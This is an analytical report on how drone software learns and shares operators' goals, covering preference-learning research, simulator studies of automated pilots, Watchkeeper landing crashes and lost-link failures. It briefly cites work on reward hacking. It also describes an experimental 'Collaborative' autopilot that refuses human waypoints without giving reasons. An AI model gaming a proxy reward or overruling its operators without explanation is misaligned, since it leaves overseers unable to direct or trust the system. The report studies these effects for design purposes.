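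RINAO deals with the problem more bluntly, by not carrying an operator's preferences over between rounds of inputs, because the needs of a mission can change at any moment. Ray, Singer and Ahmed had already warned in *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (2022) that conditions can vary drastically within a single mission, and that highly sophisticated ready-made autonomy tends to be brittle. Starting afresh keeps old goals from being applied to new conditions, but only if the operator notices the change and enters new inputs. RINAO estimates its uncertainty about each cell, but only from features in the model, so a storm won't change the estimate if wind isn't one of those features.

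### Later ways of learning what changes with the weather

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes software that shows the designer several candidate goals and asks which is best, choosing the questions that should reveal most about the true goal. This approach substantially outperformed the 2017 method in new environments. For the hiker, a useful question would be whether a goal that favours exposed ground is better than one that avoids it, which an experienced rescuer can answer in seconds. Ray wants to add a similar feature to SAFARI so that the software can ask operators what they meant.

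The software can ask about a storm only if someone has thought of it first. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of goals that correlate well enough with the true one, instead of relying on one stated goal. This protects against many kinds of error in the stated goal, but a storm can break the correlation, for example by making trails a poor guide to where hikers are.

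A drone could also learn in advance how conditions change the importance of a feature. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot near a stove. The owner always prefers safety to speed, but distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. The software asks people to compare two situations on one feature at a time, such as which has the more acceptable distance from the stove. In simulations, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to learn a new task equally well. A drone could similarly learn that shelter matters more as the wind rises, so the operator would not have to redraw the map after every change in the forecast.

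A search drone would probably have to learn what matters separately for each operator. When 12 people taught the system how far a robot should keep a sharp utensil from a person, six had roughly the same pattern in mind and the other six had five different ones. The system also had trouble learning that a feature can stop mattering altogether, for example when the stove is off. A search drone with that fault might keep favouring sheltered ground in calm weather.

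*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the purpose behind a person's demonstrations. The model compares what the person did with what they could have done, then states the intent in words. If someone keeps coffee away from a laptop, the model should conclude that liquids don't belong near electronics, not merely that the robot should avoid laptops. With unfamiliar objects, a robot arm using this method predicted people's preferences better than versions that relied on similar appearance or names, by about 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones.

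Similarly, a search drone could watch a rescuer sweep the trails in fair weather and infer that the rescuer was looking where a lost hiker would probably go. That intent would still make sense after a storm, when the hiker might head for the trees behind the ridge instead. But Amin and colleagues warn that a language model may state the intent too narrowly or too broadly, and their system does not yet hold back when it is unsure. If it inferred only that the rescuer likes trails, the drone would still search the exposed trail after the storm.

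## Sharing control with an automated pilot on surveillance flights

Software that has learned an operator's priorities before take-off still needs rules about who decides what in the air. Researchers often describe this division as a level of autonomy, and Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for it in 1978. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. The agent in Mercado's experiment, which recommended plan A and waited for an answer, was at about level 5.

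### An analyst aboard an aircraft that flies itself

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) at Georgia Tech put people with little or no flying experience in a mock cockpit with an automated pilot. In the scenario, the military has lost the satellite links that control its surveillance drones, so it sends newly recruited intelligence analysts up in self-flying aircraft. They must classify every ship in an area off San Diego as quickly as possible, while flying over armed enemy ships as little as possible. A ring around each armed ship marks the range of its weapons, and the aircraft takes damage inside the ring.

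Thirty people completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 27 of them, 22 of whom had never flown an aircraft. Each person flew eight missions, one easy and one hard with each of four behaviours. The easy missions had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the hard ones had 20 ships moving at 15 knots.

| Behaviour | Who chooses the route | Who keeps clear of armed ships |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | The automated pilot flies a preset search pattern but always obeys a waypoint from the human | The human |
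| Collaborative | As above, but the automated pilot can refuse a waypoint without giving a reason | The human |
| Collision Avoidance | The human can set waypoints, and the automated pilot bends the path around armed ships | Both |
| Search Optimization | The automated pilot suggests a better pattern on request, and the human accepts or rejects it | The human |

The preset pattern in Waypoint did not account for where the armed ships were. Someone already busy classifying ships also had to notice that the aircraft was heading for a ring and click on a safer point. Only the human could correct the default plan when conditions changed in this way.

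### How Collision Avoidance works

Collision Avoidance used a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the aircraft may approach a danger. Let d be the distance to an armed ship and R the radius of its ring. The formula is

h = d² − R²,

which is positive outside the ring and zero at its edge. The software requires that h never shrink faster than a × h, where a is a constant. Far from the ship, h is large and the aircraft can approach quickly. Near the edge, the permitted speed falls toward zero.

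Suppose the ring has a radius of 3 km, the ship is stationary and a is 0.1 per second. An aircraft flying straight at the ship could approach at up to 160 metres per second when it is 5 km away, 88 at 4 km and 10 at 3.1 km. At each moment, the software looks at the control inputs that would keep the aircraft within this limit for every armed ship, and picks the one closest to the input needed to follow the route.

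The ring is therefore a fixed limit, like the ban on strikes in the MIT experiment. But the formula also slows the aircraft outside the ring, without accounting for the lost time.

### Less damage and longer flights

Three papers report the results. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* compares all four behaviours, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* focuses on Waypoint and Collision Avoidance, and *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots* covers what participants thought of them.

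In the hard missions, flights lasted longer, the aircraft took more damage, and participants reported more mental demand, effort and frustration than in the easy ones (p < 0.0001 for each). Participants also answered one question about the situation after each mission, and 79% answered correctly in the easy missions, compared with 61% in the hard ones.

The evidence on the behaviours is weaker. Collision Avoidance reduced damage and lengthened flights in the hard missions, but Agbeyibor and colleagues show this in plots without a significance test. Participants' scores in the hard missions also varied less with Collision Avoidance. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weighted damage and time equally, the middle half of participants spanned 0.057 with Collision Avoidance and 0.163 with Waypoint.

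Some flights went worse than that range suggests. When rings overlapped or ships closed in, the software sometimes found no safe control input. It gave no warning and flew on into the ring unless the human took over. The damage plot for the hard missions omits five extreme results and shows another five outliers caused by such failures, which is a lot for a study with fewer than 30 people.

After the hard missions, 70% of participants answered the question about the situation correctly with Waypoint, but only 44% did with Collision Avoidance (p = 0.014). Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest that people relied too heavily on the automated pilot or had too much to do. The questions may also have differed in difficulty. In the examples they give, participants had to say how many red ships had appeared, with a margin of one either way, after using Waypoint, and which quarter of the map had been emptiest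 after using Collision Avoidance.

Frustration also differed significantly between behaviours (p = 0.0005). It was highest with Collaborative, which participants blamed on the unexplained refusals. Participants' ratings of their own performance differed too (p = 0.0019), but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Collaborative has the best ratings in the results section, but according to the discussion section it lowered them. Mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly.

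Participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, after all eight missions, so the results don't show which behaviour they trusted most. In interviews, Collision Avoidance was the clear favourite. Agbeyibor and colleagues report that participants liked keeping full authority over where to go while getting help with the armed ships. Most said they would still hesitate in real life to trust the automated pilot close to enemy ships.

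In their paper, the researchers report no significant relationship between trust, awareness or self-rated performance and either damage or flight time. These results don't support the conclusion in their slides that good teamwork went with good mission results on every scale. Higher mental demand went with longer flights, with a correlation of 0.37 and a reported p-value below 0.001, but a correlation of that size among 27 people would have a p-value of about 0.06.

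### Relaxing the limit when the operator is watching

Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, tried to recover the lost time with a version that tracked the operator's eyes. While the operator looked at the main display, the constant *a* rose gradually, to as much as 100 times its starting value, and the aircraft could approach the rings faster. When the operator looked away, *a* fell again, but the edge of each ring stayed in the same place throughout.

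Twenty-one people flew with Waypoint, Collision Avoidance and the new adaptive behaviour. Missions took an average of 229 seconds with Waypoint, 367 with Collision Avoidance and 241 with the adaptive behaviour. Collision Avoidance was significantly slower than the other two, which did not differ significantly. Collision Avoidance and the adaptive behaviour both almost eliminated damage. Participants reported the highest workload with Waypoint and the lowest with Collision Avoidance.

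Where an operator looks is only a rough measure of what they know. In the 2024 experiment, people looked at the display as much with Collision Avoidance as with Waypoint, but fewer could answer the question about the hard missions. In the 2025 task, operators also had to report enemy ships by radio, and the software counted a glance at the radio panel as inattention. An operator could also watch the display constantly without having heard that the commander's priorities had changed.

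### Four drones and a safe road for a convoy

A remote operator with several drones has less time to check any one decision. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, asked how much of the target labelling the drones should take over. The analysis covers 41 people, who each supervised four simulated drones in four five-minute missions. Each drone flew along a possible convoy route and photographed the people it detected. The operator had to make sure that each person in the photographs was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose the route free of enemies.

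In the manual condition, the drones found targets but did not help label them. In the advice condition, a drone suggested a label and the operator entered one. With consent, the drone filled in the label and the operator confirmed or changed it. With veto, the drone filed the label itself, and the operator could review it afterwards. Despite its name, veto is level 7 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, because the drone did not wait for an objection. The drones missed about 8% of targets and mislabelled about 8% of those they found.

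| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Operators who chose the wrong route, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto were significantly better than manual and advice on accuracy, workload and stress. They did not differ significantly from each other, but operators left the most labelling errors uncorrected under veto. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions, but Rebensky and colleagues had removed six people with extreme scores for trust or distrust, which may have made a difference harder to find.

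Route choice is the result closest to the mission's purpose, and it did not show the same pattern as accuracy in identifying targets. Operators with advice identified fewer targets correctly than those with veto, but none of them sent the convoy the wrong way. The accuracy score counts every target equally, but a missed enemy hardly matters on a road where the operator has already marked two others. The route results are only suggestive, because even the largest difference, four wrong choices against none, has a p-value of about 0.13 on an exact paired test.

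### An assistant for drones over a wildfire

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a NASA simulation of in-flight emergencies. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire and the lines bulldozers had cut to contain it. Each pilot flew four missions of about 15 minutes, two with a software assistant and two without. In one mission of each pair, a drone's battery drained unusually fast. In the other, worsening weather cut visibility for all four drones.

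Pilots responded with ready-made "plays", such as returning a drone to base or giving its remaining route to another drone. The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, recommended a play once the score reached 50, and gave an explanation if the pilot typed "why". The researchers had scripted the scores, so the study tested how pilots responded to warnings, not whether software could produce good ones.

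Without the assistant, only two of the ten pilots acted on the battery problem and five acted on the weather. With it, all ten acted on both. The paper reports no significant difference in performance, but an exact paired test on these counts gives p-values of about 0.008 for the battery and 0.06 for the weather. Pilots took an average of 34 seconds to respond to the weather with the assistant and 67 seconds without it, but the second average excludes the five who never responded.

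The ratings hardly changed. Workload averaged 20.9 with the assistant and 22.4 without it, situation awareness 27.3 and 27.4, and trust 4.6 and 4.3 out of 5. None of these differences was significant. Most pilots missed a failing battery without the assistant, but they couldn't take a problem they hadn't noticed into account when rating their own awareness, and their average rating was almost the same as with the assistant.

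Two pilots acted on the battery problem without help. One of them called the drone home but never reassigned its route. This sensible response saved the drone but fell short of the flight's purpose, because part of the fire went unmapped.

### Which decisions the machines took

| Study | Machine decided alone | Machine proposed | Person decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agbeyibor and colleagues | The default search pattern, and detours or refusals in some behaviours | A better search pattern, on request | Waypoints and the classification of ships |
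| Rebensky and colleagues | Flight paths and photographs, plus labels with veto | Labels, with advice and consent | Corrections to labels and the convoy's route |
| Dulchinos and colleagues | Flight along the assigned routes | A play for each emergency | Whether to use that play or another |

A single level on the ten-level scale describes these arrangements poorly. With Collision Avoidance, the automated pilot avoided armed ships without asking the human, but the human chose the destination. With Collaborative, the human proposed and the automated pilot could refuse, which has no obvious place on the scale. A commander would learn more from a list of decisions and who makes each one.

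That list does not include the purpose. In all three studies, the researchers set the goals in advance and kept them fixed, so neither the person nor the machine had to work out what a commander now wanted.

### Good scores for the wrong mission

None of these studies measured agreement with a commander's intent. The closest measure concerned the convoy's route, but that had one correct answer, which the briefing made clear. The other measures were performance scored by a fixed formula, workload, awareness and trust, all of which can improve while the drone's plan still differs from the commander's intent.

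The Georgia Tech score is 1 minus the weighted average of damage and flight time, each measured as a share of the worst possible. In an invented example, Waypoint leads to damage of 0.5 and a flight time of 0.6, while Collision Avoidance leads to damage of 0 and a flight time of 0.9.

| Commander's weights | Waypoint | Collision Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Damage 50%, time 50% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Damage 25%, time 75% | 0.425 | 0.325 |

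Collision Avoidance is the better choice when the weights are equal. If the commander then needs a warning quickly and will risk the aircraft to get it, the same behaviour has a mismatch of 0.1. The operator may still find it restful and trust it more after every safe flight, and it would still do better on the researchers' equal-weight score. Agbeyibor and colleagues acknowledge that speed might matter more than the aircraft's safety when nobody is aboard.

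NASA's assistant could have the same problem. Its designers defined mission risk as the risk of finishing late, injuring someone, losing a drone or creating an unacceptable workload. The definition leaves out how urgently anyone needs the map. If a fire crew's escape depended on one more pass, a commander might accept the loss of a drone, but the assistant would count only the danger of making the pass. A pilot who trusted the assistant more would be more likely to skip the pass and bring the drone home.

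A team can agree on a strategy and still have the wrong one. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside a second one that software controlled. Some first read a six-page description of the software, some practised with it, and some did neither. The groups' average scores were almost the same, at 1,287, 1,295 and 1,275 respectively. In interviews, 23 participants said that understanding how the software made decisions had helped them predict its behaviour and align it with their own strategy.

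The scoring favored preserving the aircraft, since each of its ten health points left at the end earned 70 points, while identifying a ship's weapons earned 5. In line with this scoring, many people who had read the description left all the weapon identification to the software, which could not finish it alone in the time allowed. They typically scored about 1,300, slightly above average, with some weapons still unidentified. A commander planning a safe passage for other ships might have wanted those weapons identified.

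Researchers could test for this in a simulator by changing the orders partway through a flight, as the MIT experiment did. They could tell some operators that speed now mattered more than damage, leave the automated pilot's settings alone, and score each flight by the new priorities. This would show whether the behaviour people liked best also made them slower to notice that it no longer suited the mission.

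## Watchkeeper: a surveillance drone's automatic systems in bad weather

In the simulators, an operator who chose poorly lost only points. The British Army's Watchkeeper is a real surveillance drone with a similar division of control, in which people give the commands and software does the flying. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* reports that five of the Army's 54 Watchkeepers crashed between 2014 and 2018. Weather contributed to at least three of the crashes, and the crew had switched off the automatic landing protections before two of them.

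### How the software detects a touchdown

Watchkeeper is 6.5 metres long, weighs up to 500 kg, and carries cameras and a radar that can form images through cloud. The crew sit in a container on the ground and send commands such as "land", but only the onboard computer can move the control surfaces. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the official report on the second crash, describes the normal landing sequence:

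1. At the "connect point", roughly 110 metres above the ground, the software switches on two laser altimeters and steers the aircraft onto a three-degree descent.
2. Closer in, it uses the lasers to correct the height it gets from GPS.
3. At 7 metres, it makes the descent shallower.
4. At 1 metre, it opens a short window in which it can register a touchdown.
5. After a touchdown, it pushes the nose down to put weight on the steerable nose wheel.

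The last step is safe only if the aircraft really is on the ground, and the landing software had no switch on the wheels to confirm this. Thales UK, the main contractor, had dropped the switch because rough landing strips were likely to break it. The software inferred a touchdown from the aircraft's motion instead, by checking whether

vertical acceleration measure − pitch rate > 7.

The pitch rate, in degrees per second, is negative when the nose is dropping. A real touchdown jolts the aircraft upward as the nose falls, so the result is large. But the aircraft can pass the test without any jolt if its nose drops fast enough. With a pitch rate of −12 and an acceleration measure of −4, for example, the result is 8.

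The software also monitors the approach, and if something goes outside its limits, it abandons the landing and climbs to try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The crew can override many of these checks one at a time, or select Master Override, which suppresses every automatic abort but leaves the crew's own abort button working.

### Fog at Boscombe Down

On 2 November 2015, Watchkeeper WK006 took off from Boscombe Down in southern England in fog, with visibility of 150 metres. The flight was practice for two newly qualified operators, whom the Army needed as instructors for a course starting in January. Their captain, an instructor with 92 hours of live Watchkeeper flying, saw the fog as a good chance to show them what the radar could do.

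The weather did not improve as forecast. When the crew began their first approach that afternoon, the cloud base was below 100 feet and the ground radar that normally guides landings had failed, so the aircraft had to land by GPS. The crew's reference cards told them to override the ground-proximity check in low cloud, because cloud beneath the aircraft could trigger false warnings. They did so with the override labelled "altitude deviation". Its label and that of the ground-proximity override were swapped, which was a known fault.

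| | First approach | Second approach | Third approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at connect point | 15:38 | 15:42 | 15:49 |
| Laser height readings | 0.53 and 0.85 m | 0.25 and 0.78 m | 0.34 and 0.94 m |
| False touchdown | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks overridden | Ground proximity | Ground proximity | All |
| Result | Automatic go-around | Automatic go-around | Crash |

The lasers were working but were measuring the distance to the cloud just below the aircraft. Watchkeeper's technical manual gave them a useful range of 1 to 30 metres, so they were unlikely to detect the ground from the connect point. The software didn't compare their readings with GPS or air-pressure height at that point, and each time it opened the touchdown window more than 300 feet up.

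A different check saved the aircraft twice. The software abandoned the landing if the aircraft was not rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the window opening. The crew saw the message "land status timeout", which doesn't mention height. After the first abort, they commanded "land" again in case the aircraft had not received the first command. The aircraft instead turned toward the start of the landing route, and six seconds later the crew pressed abort, which sent it back to the go-around path.

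After the second abort, the crew talked to the officer who had authorised the flight and selected Master Override so that the aircraft would not break off again. On the third approach, the aircraft reached the connect point above its descent path and dropped its nose sharply to join the path. The software registered a touchdown, then a bounce. The 2.8 seconds ran out, but Master Override suppressed the abort. Seven-tenths of a second later, the software recorded the aircraft as on the ground while it was still at a height of 325 feet.

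The aircraft continued on a normal approach for nearly a minute. At 23 feet, the software began to make the descent shallower, but it had already recorded a touchdown, so it went straight to the next step. The tail surfaces pushed the nose down, and the aircraft hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

The crew could have saved the aircraft by aborting during that minute, since any abort resets the software's record to "in the air". The only clues were a brief "air jump" message and another timeout warning. The manuals contained too little about the landing logic for a crew to work out what these meant. Even the investigators had to consult a specification owned by Elbit Systems, the Israeli company that supplied the aircraft's design, and could read it only under supervision.

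### Turbulence over a wet runway

Another Watchkeeper, WK031, had crashed at West Wales Airport a year earlier, on 16 October 2014. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* describes a training flight with a civilian crew, who decided to bring the aircraft back after 90 minutes because thunderstorms were forecast. They worried that the wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeters and cause the software to abort the landing, so they overrode the check for disagreement between height readings and also selected Master Override.

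The inquiry found that the wet runway had led to an incorrect laser reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. Without an override, a disagreement between height readings should have caused a go-around. With Master Override on, the software ignored the lasers and opened the touchdown window at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, to allow for errors in GPS height.

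That larger window gave turbulence much more time to cause a false touchdown reading. At the normal approach speed and angle, a Watchkeeper takes about 18 seconds to descend the last 20 metres but only one or two to descend the last metre. The software registered a false touchdown in the window and pushed the nose down. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft was 10 to 15 feet above the runway at the time, while IBTimes UK reports about 65 feet, close to the height at which the window opened.

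The crew's screens showed that the aircraft had landed. The crew learned of the crash from a radio call, then tried to cut the engine, but this had no effect. The inquiry did not blame them for the accident, but found that they lacked awareness of the weather and that the manufacturer had supplied too little information about the override.

### Where intent explains something

In the search for the hiker, the weather affected where a drone should look, while at Boscombe Down it affected whether the drone could measure its own height. The four accidents below can be classified by the causes of mismatch, with ordinary technical faults as a separate category.

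| Aircraft | Weather | Failure | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| WK031, 16 October 2014 | Storms forecast, wet runway | Turbulence registered as a touchdown | Changed conditions led to an early return, then misread conditions caused the crash |
| WK006, 2 November 2015 | Fog and low cloud | Cloud registered as ground | Misread conditions |
| WK042, 3 February 2017 | Bad-weather trial | Moisture in an airspeed sensor, then a stall | Misread conditions caused by a sensor fault |
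| WK043, 24 March 2017 | Fair | Computer failure | Ordinary technical fault |

The Defence Safety Authority (2019) investigated the loss of WK042 in the sea north of West Wales Airport. Cambrian News' *Military inquiry after drone crashed into sea* reports that the aircraft was testing a new ice detector when moisture built up in one of the tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure. The moisture made the automatic flight controls malfunction. WK043 fell into Cardigan Bay about 20 minutes into a training flight, and Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* lists inadequate training as a contributing factor.

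Commander's intent does not help explain the 2017 crashes or the last two seconds of the earlier ones, because no commander would want a drone to stall into the sea or dive into a runway. The causes were in the sensors and software, and an engineer could fix them without knowing the purpose of the flights.

Intent helps to explain the decisions before the crash at Boscombe Down. The flight was meant to prepare two future instructors, and the fog suited that purpose while the aircraft was in the air. Landing between 15:30 and 16:00 was part of the plan but not part of that purpose. The captain felt pressed by the crew's duty hours and by nightfall, as neither the crew nor the ground team was used to night landings. But the duty period had three hours left, WK006 was the only aircraft due to use the airfield, and an extension to the landing slot was probably available. At the average rate of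 use, the aircraft had fuel for about seven more hours.

The investigators thought it was reasonable to launch because the official documents set no cloud or visibility limits for landing. But their list of 11 contributory factors included both the decision to fly with low cloud forecast for the landing and the repeated attempts to land.

### What the people in control could correct

The WK006 crew's intervention removed the check that was protecting the aircraft, even though the crew had the right purpose and knew that the aircraft was in the air, which its software had not detected. This counts against a common argument for keeping a person in control, which is that the person will notice when the machine departs from its purpose and correct it. In the terms used for Mercado's experiment, using Master Override was a wrongful rejection, because the software was right to abandon the landing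 even though it had the wrong height.

Whether a crew should override an automatic abort depends on the stakes as well as on how often such aborts are false alarms, as with a drone's decision to ask its operator. Overriding is worthwhile only if the expected loss from a crash is smaller than the cost of going around again. The second approach began about five minutes after the first, so another attempt would have used roughly half a kilogram of fuel. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) values the aircraft at £1 million. Even if going around again had cost £1,000, which seems generous, the crew would have needed to be more than 99.9% sure that the abort was unnecessary to justify overriding it.

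However, repeated go-arounds would not have landed the aircraft safely. The same cloud would probably have opened the touchdown window each time, and even when the weather improved slightly an hour after the crash, the cloud base was probably still below the connect point. An override might have been a sensible gamble if fuel had been so low that another go-around would probably have lost the aircraft, or if a go-around would have taken WK031 into a thunderstorm. Thales recommended Master Override for landings where a go-around might put lives at greater risk, and the investigators called its use at Boscombe Down premature.

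Involving another person didn't help either. The authorising officer was supposed to check the crew's decisions, but did not put on a headset and so could not discuss the problem fully. The officer had taken a general course on authorising flights but had not been trained to authorise Watchkeeper flights. Nobody asked senior officers or the manufacturer for advice before selecting the override, although crews of the Royal Air Force's Reaper drones routinely seek such advice.

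Since 2013, Thales had restricted its own Watchkeeper flights from West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the connect point, but it had not told the Army's operators or the ministry's airworthiness authority. Its user documents described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, wrote that this was untrue and had probably led operators to expect too much of the aircraft.

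The accidents don't show that crews should be prevented from intervening. The crew's manual abort after the first approach corrected a wrong turn within seconds, because they could see the turn on their screen and knew what the button did. With Master Override, they couldn't see the fault on their screen and didn't know what the button did. Showing the laser height of less than a metre beside the GPS height of 110 metres would have made the fault much easier to recognise.

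### Recommendations and later losses

The first crash had already given some warning about Master Override. The Military Aviation Authority issued safety advice in February 2015, and the Army resumed flying the following month. But nobody was formally required to respond to the advice, and the Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) came out nine months after the second crash.

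After the loss of WK006, the Defence Safety Authority (2016) recommended changing the software so that it could not register a touchdown in the air, and searching for every other circumstance that might produce a false one. It also wanted:

- limits on cloud and visibility for landing, based on tests of what the aircraft could actually do
- an end to the "all-weather" description in manuals and training
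- a full account of the landing logic for crews, and live weather information in the control station
- specific training for authorising officers
- regular exchanges of safety information between Thales, the ministry and the Army

Some of the same problems appeared in the reports on the 2017 crashes. According to Janes, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a later head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". He also thought they made too little use of simulation and flight data, and that the system was needlessly complex for its crews.

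A fifth aircraft, WK050, landed beyond its planned touchdown point on 13 June 2018 and hit a tree near a school in Aberporth. The Ministry of Defence said it had acted on the problems. It released its report (Ministry of Defence, 2019) in response to a freedom of information request, but withheld some of the contractor's technical details to protect commercial interests.

In November 2024, the defence secretary, John Healey, announced that Britain would retire Watchkeeper.

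## Losing the radio link: preset returns and orders loaded before launch

The Watchkeeper crew at Boscombe Down could have saved their aircraft by pressing one button, because the radio link still worked. A drone that has lost its link can't receive such a correction. It follows instructions that somebody loaded earlier, and how well these serve the commander depends on how well that person foresaw the situation.

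### What a drone can do without its operator

A drone's radio link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which sends back its position and pictures. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, defines a lost link as the loss of positive control when a necessary link fails. Most large drones then fly a preset path, typically back to base, where a local radio can reconnect with them, but the procedures vary considerably between aircraft and missions.

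On small drones, the user often picks the response to a lost data link from a menu. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists the choices: ignore it, hold, return, land, stop the motors, or shut down all controls, which can release a parachute. For most failures, the drone first holds for a set number of seconds so that the user can take over. The user can also choose flight modes in which the drone ignores a lost link and carries on.

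| Response | When it suits the mission | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The break will probably be short | Fuel, and room in airspace that others use |
| Climb | High ground is blocking the radio | Concealment, and the view from below the cloud |
| Return | The aircraft or its recordings matter more than further watching | The target goes unwatched |
| Land or parachute | Ending the flight at a known place protects people | The aircraft, if the enemy gets there first |
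| Continue | The plan still fits, and the findings can wait | Nobody can correct an error |

Suppose the drone is on the valley route in the mountain pass and the ridge blocks its radio. The convoy takes 40 minutes to get from the pass to the battalion, and the drone needs 15 minutes to fly back into radio range. If the drone keeps watching until it sees the convoy and then flies back to report, the battalion gets 25 minutes' warning. If it returns as soon as the link fails, the drone is safe but the battalion gets no warning. If the convoy needs only 10 minutes, flying back takes too long, and the drone should instead climb above the ridge to transmit, even though the enemy may notice it. A preset that depends only on the radio would trigger the same action whether the convoy needs 40 minutes or 10, because the radio is in the same state.

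Holding has destroyed aircraft, even though it sounds like the cautious choice. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) covers US Army accidents from 2011 to 2017. Among the 35 most serious accidents to the Gray Eagle, a large drone, seven involved lost links, and in two the aircraft ran out of fuel in a holding pattern. In 2011, a smaller drone called the Shadow was holding over Afghanistan when it and a C-130 transport plane collided.

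A preset can limit such losses by combining several responses. Under the US Air Force's *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a Shadow that loses its link follows steps its crew loaded before launch. It waits 15 seconds, flies to a chosen holding point inside its assigned airspace and circles there. If the link has not returned after an hour, the drone stops its engine and opens a parachute.

Continuing after the link is lost can go wrong within seconds. Air Force Special Operations Command describes an MQ-9 Reaper that lost its link during take-off, while the pilot was correcting a drift to the left. The software was designed to continue a take-off if it detected no uplink at speeds above 50 knots. With nobody correcting the drift, the aircraft left the runway, hit a sign and burned.

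The choice of preset may have little effect on other air traffic. Fern and colleagues had 12 retired air traffic controllers manage simulated busy airspace near Los Angeles with one drone in it. After losing its link, the drone turned back within a minute, turned back after eight minutes, or kept to its planned route. The controllers kept aircraft apart about equally well in each case, and neither their workload nor the flow of traffic changed significantly. With only 12 controllers, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result gives little reason to require the same preset on every flight for the sake of traffic, so the preset could be chosen to suit each mission.

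Software may also rank the responses differently from how the commander would. If two failures happen together, PX4 takes the more severe response, so a drone set to return for one and land for the other will land. That ranking makes sense over a farm at home, but landing on enemy ground may give the enemy the aircraft and everything it has recorded.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. According to FlightGlobal's *Fire Scout restrictions after lost link* (2010), the helicopter was programmed to return to base but instead flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington.

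Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) reports that the helicopter flew unguided for more than half an hour at about 2,000 feet. Its operators switched to another control station, regained control and landed it at nearby Webster Field. The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts while it investigated.

The helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington when control returned, so it was never over the city, despite the headline of The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The article quotes a Navy captain who said the helicopter had gone 23 miles. FlightGlobal gives the same distance as 20 nautical miles, but incorrectly converts it to 32 km instead of 37.

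The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the helicopter depart from its preset procedure. The Register, citing Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and that the helicopter then abandoned the routine. Returning to base was a good plan for a test flight, but the helicopter failed to carry it out. A clearer statement of the flight's purpose would not have helped. The Navy needed a second control station that day, and it needed to repair the software.

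### The Shadow in a Colorado tree

On 31 January 2017, soldiers training at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched a Shadow drone and lost contact with it almost at once. They searched the area and found nothing, and the Army concluded that the drone had probably disintegrated nearby. On 9 February, a hiker found it in a tree near Evergreen, west of Denver, with a wing missing.

Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* puts the flight at 632 miles. This is an estimate, because radar tracked only about the first 400 miles, up to the mountains near the Colorado border, and the other 232 are the distance from there to Evergreen. The estimate is plausible. The drone covered the first part in about 5 hours 10 minutes, and at the same speed the whole flight would have taken about eight hours, while a Shadow can stay up for nine. Its stated range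 of 77 miles is limited by the ground station's radio rather than by fuel.

The cause was still under investigation when the article appeared in March 2017. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on policy for unmanned systems, thought the emergency programming might have failed, since the software can send a Shadow back to its launch point. He suggested that the drone held its last heading. The radar track doesn't quite fit this explanation, because the drone flew east into New Mexico and then turned sharply north. If it had carried the one-hour holding procedure and followed it, it would have come down close to home. The drone therefore probably failed to carry out its preset, but this is unproven, since a crew could also have launched it with a faulty preset or none.

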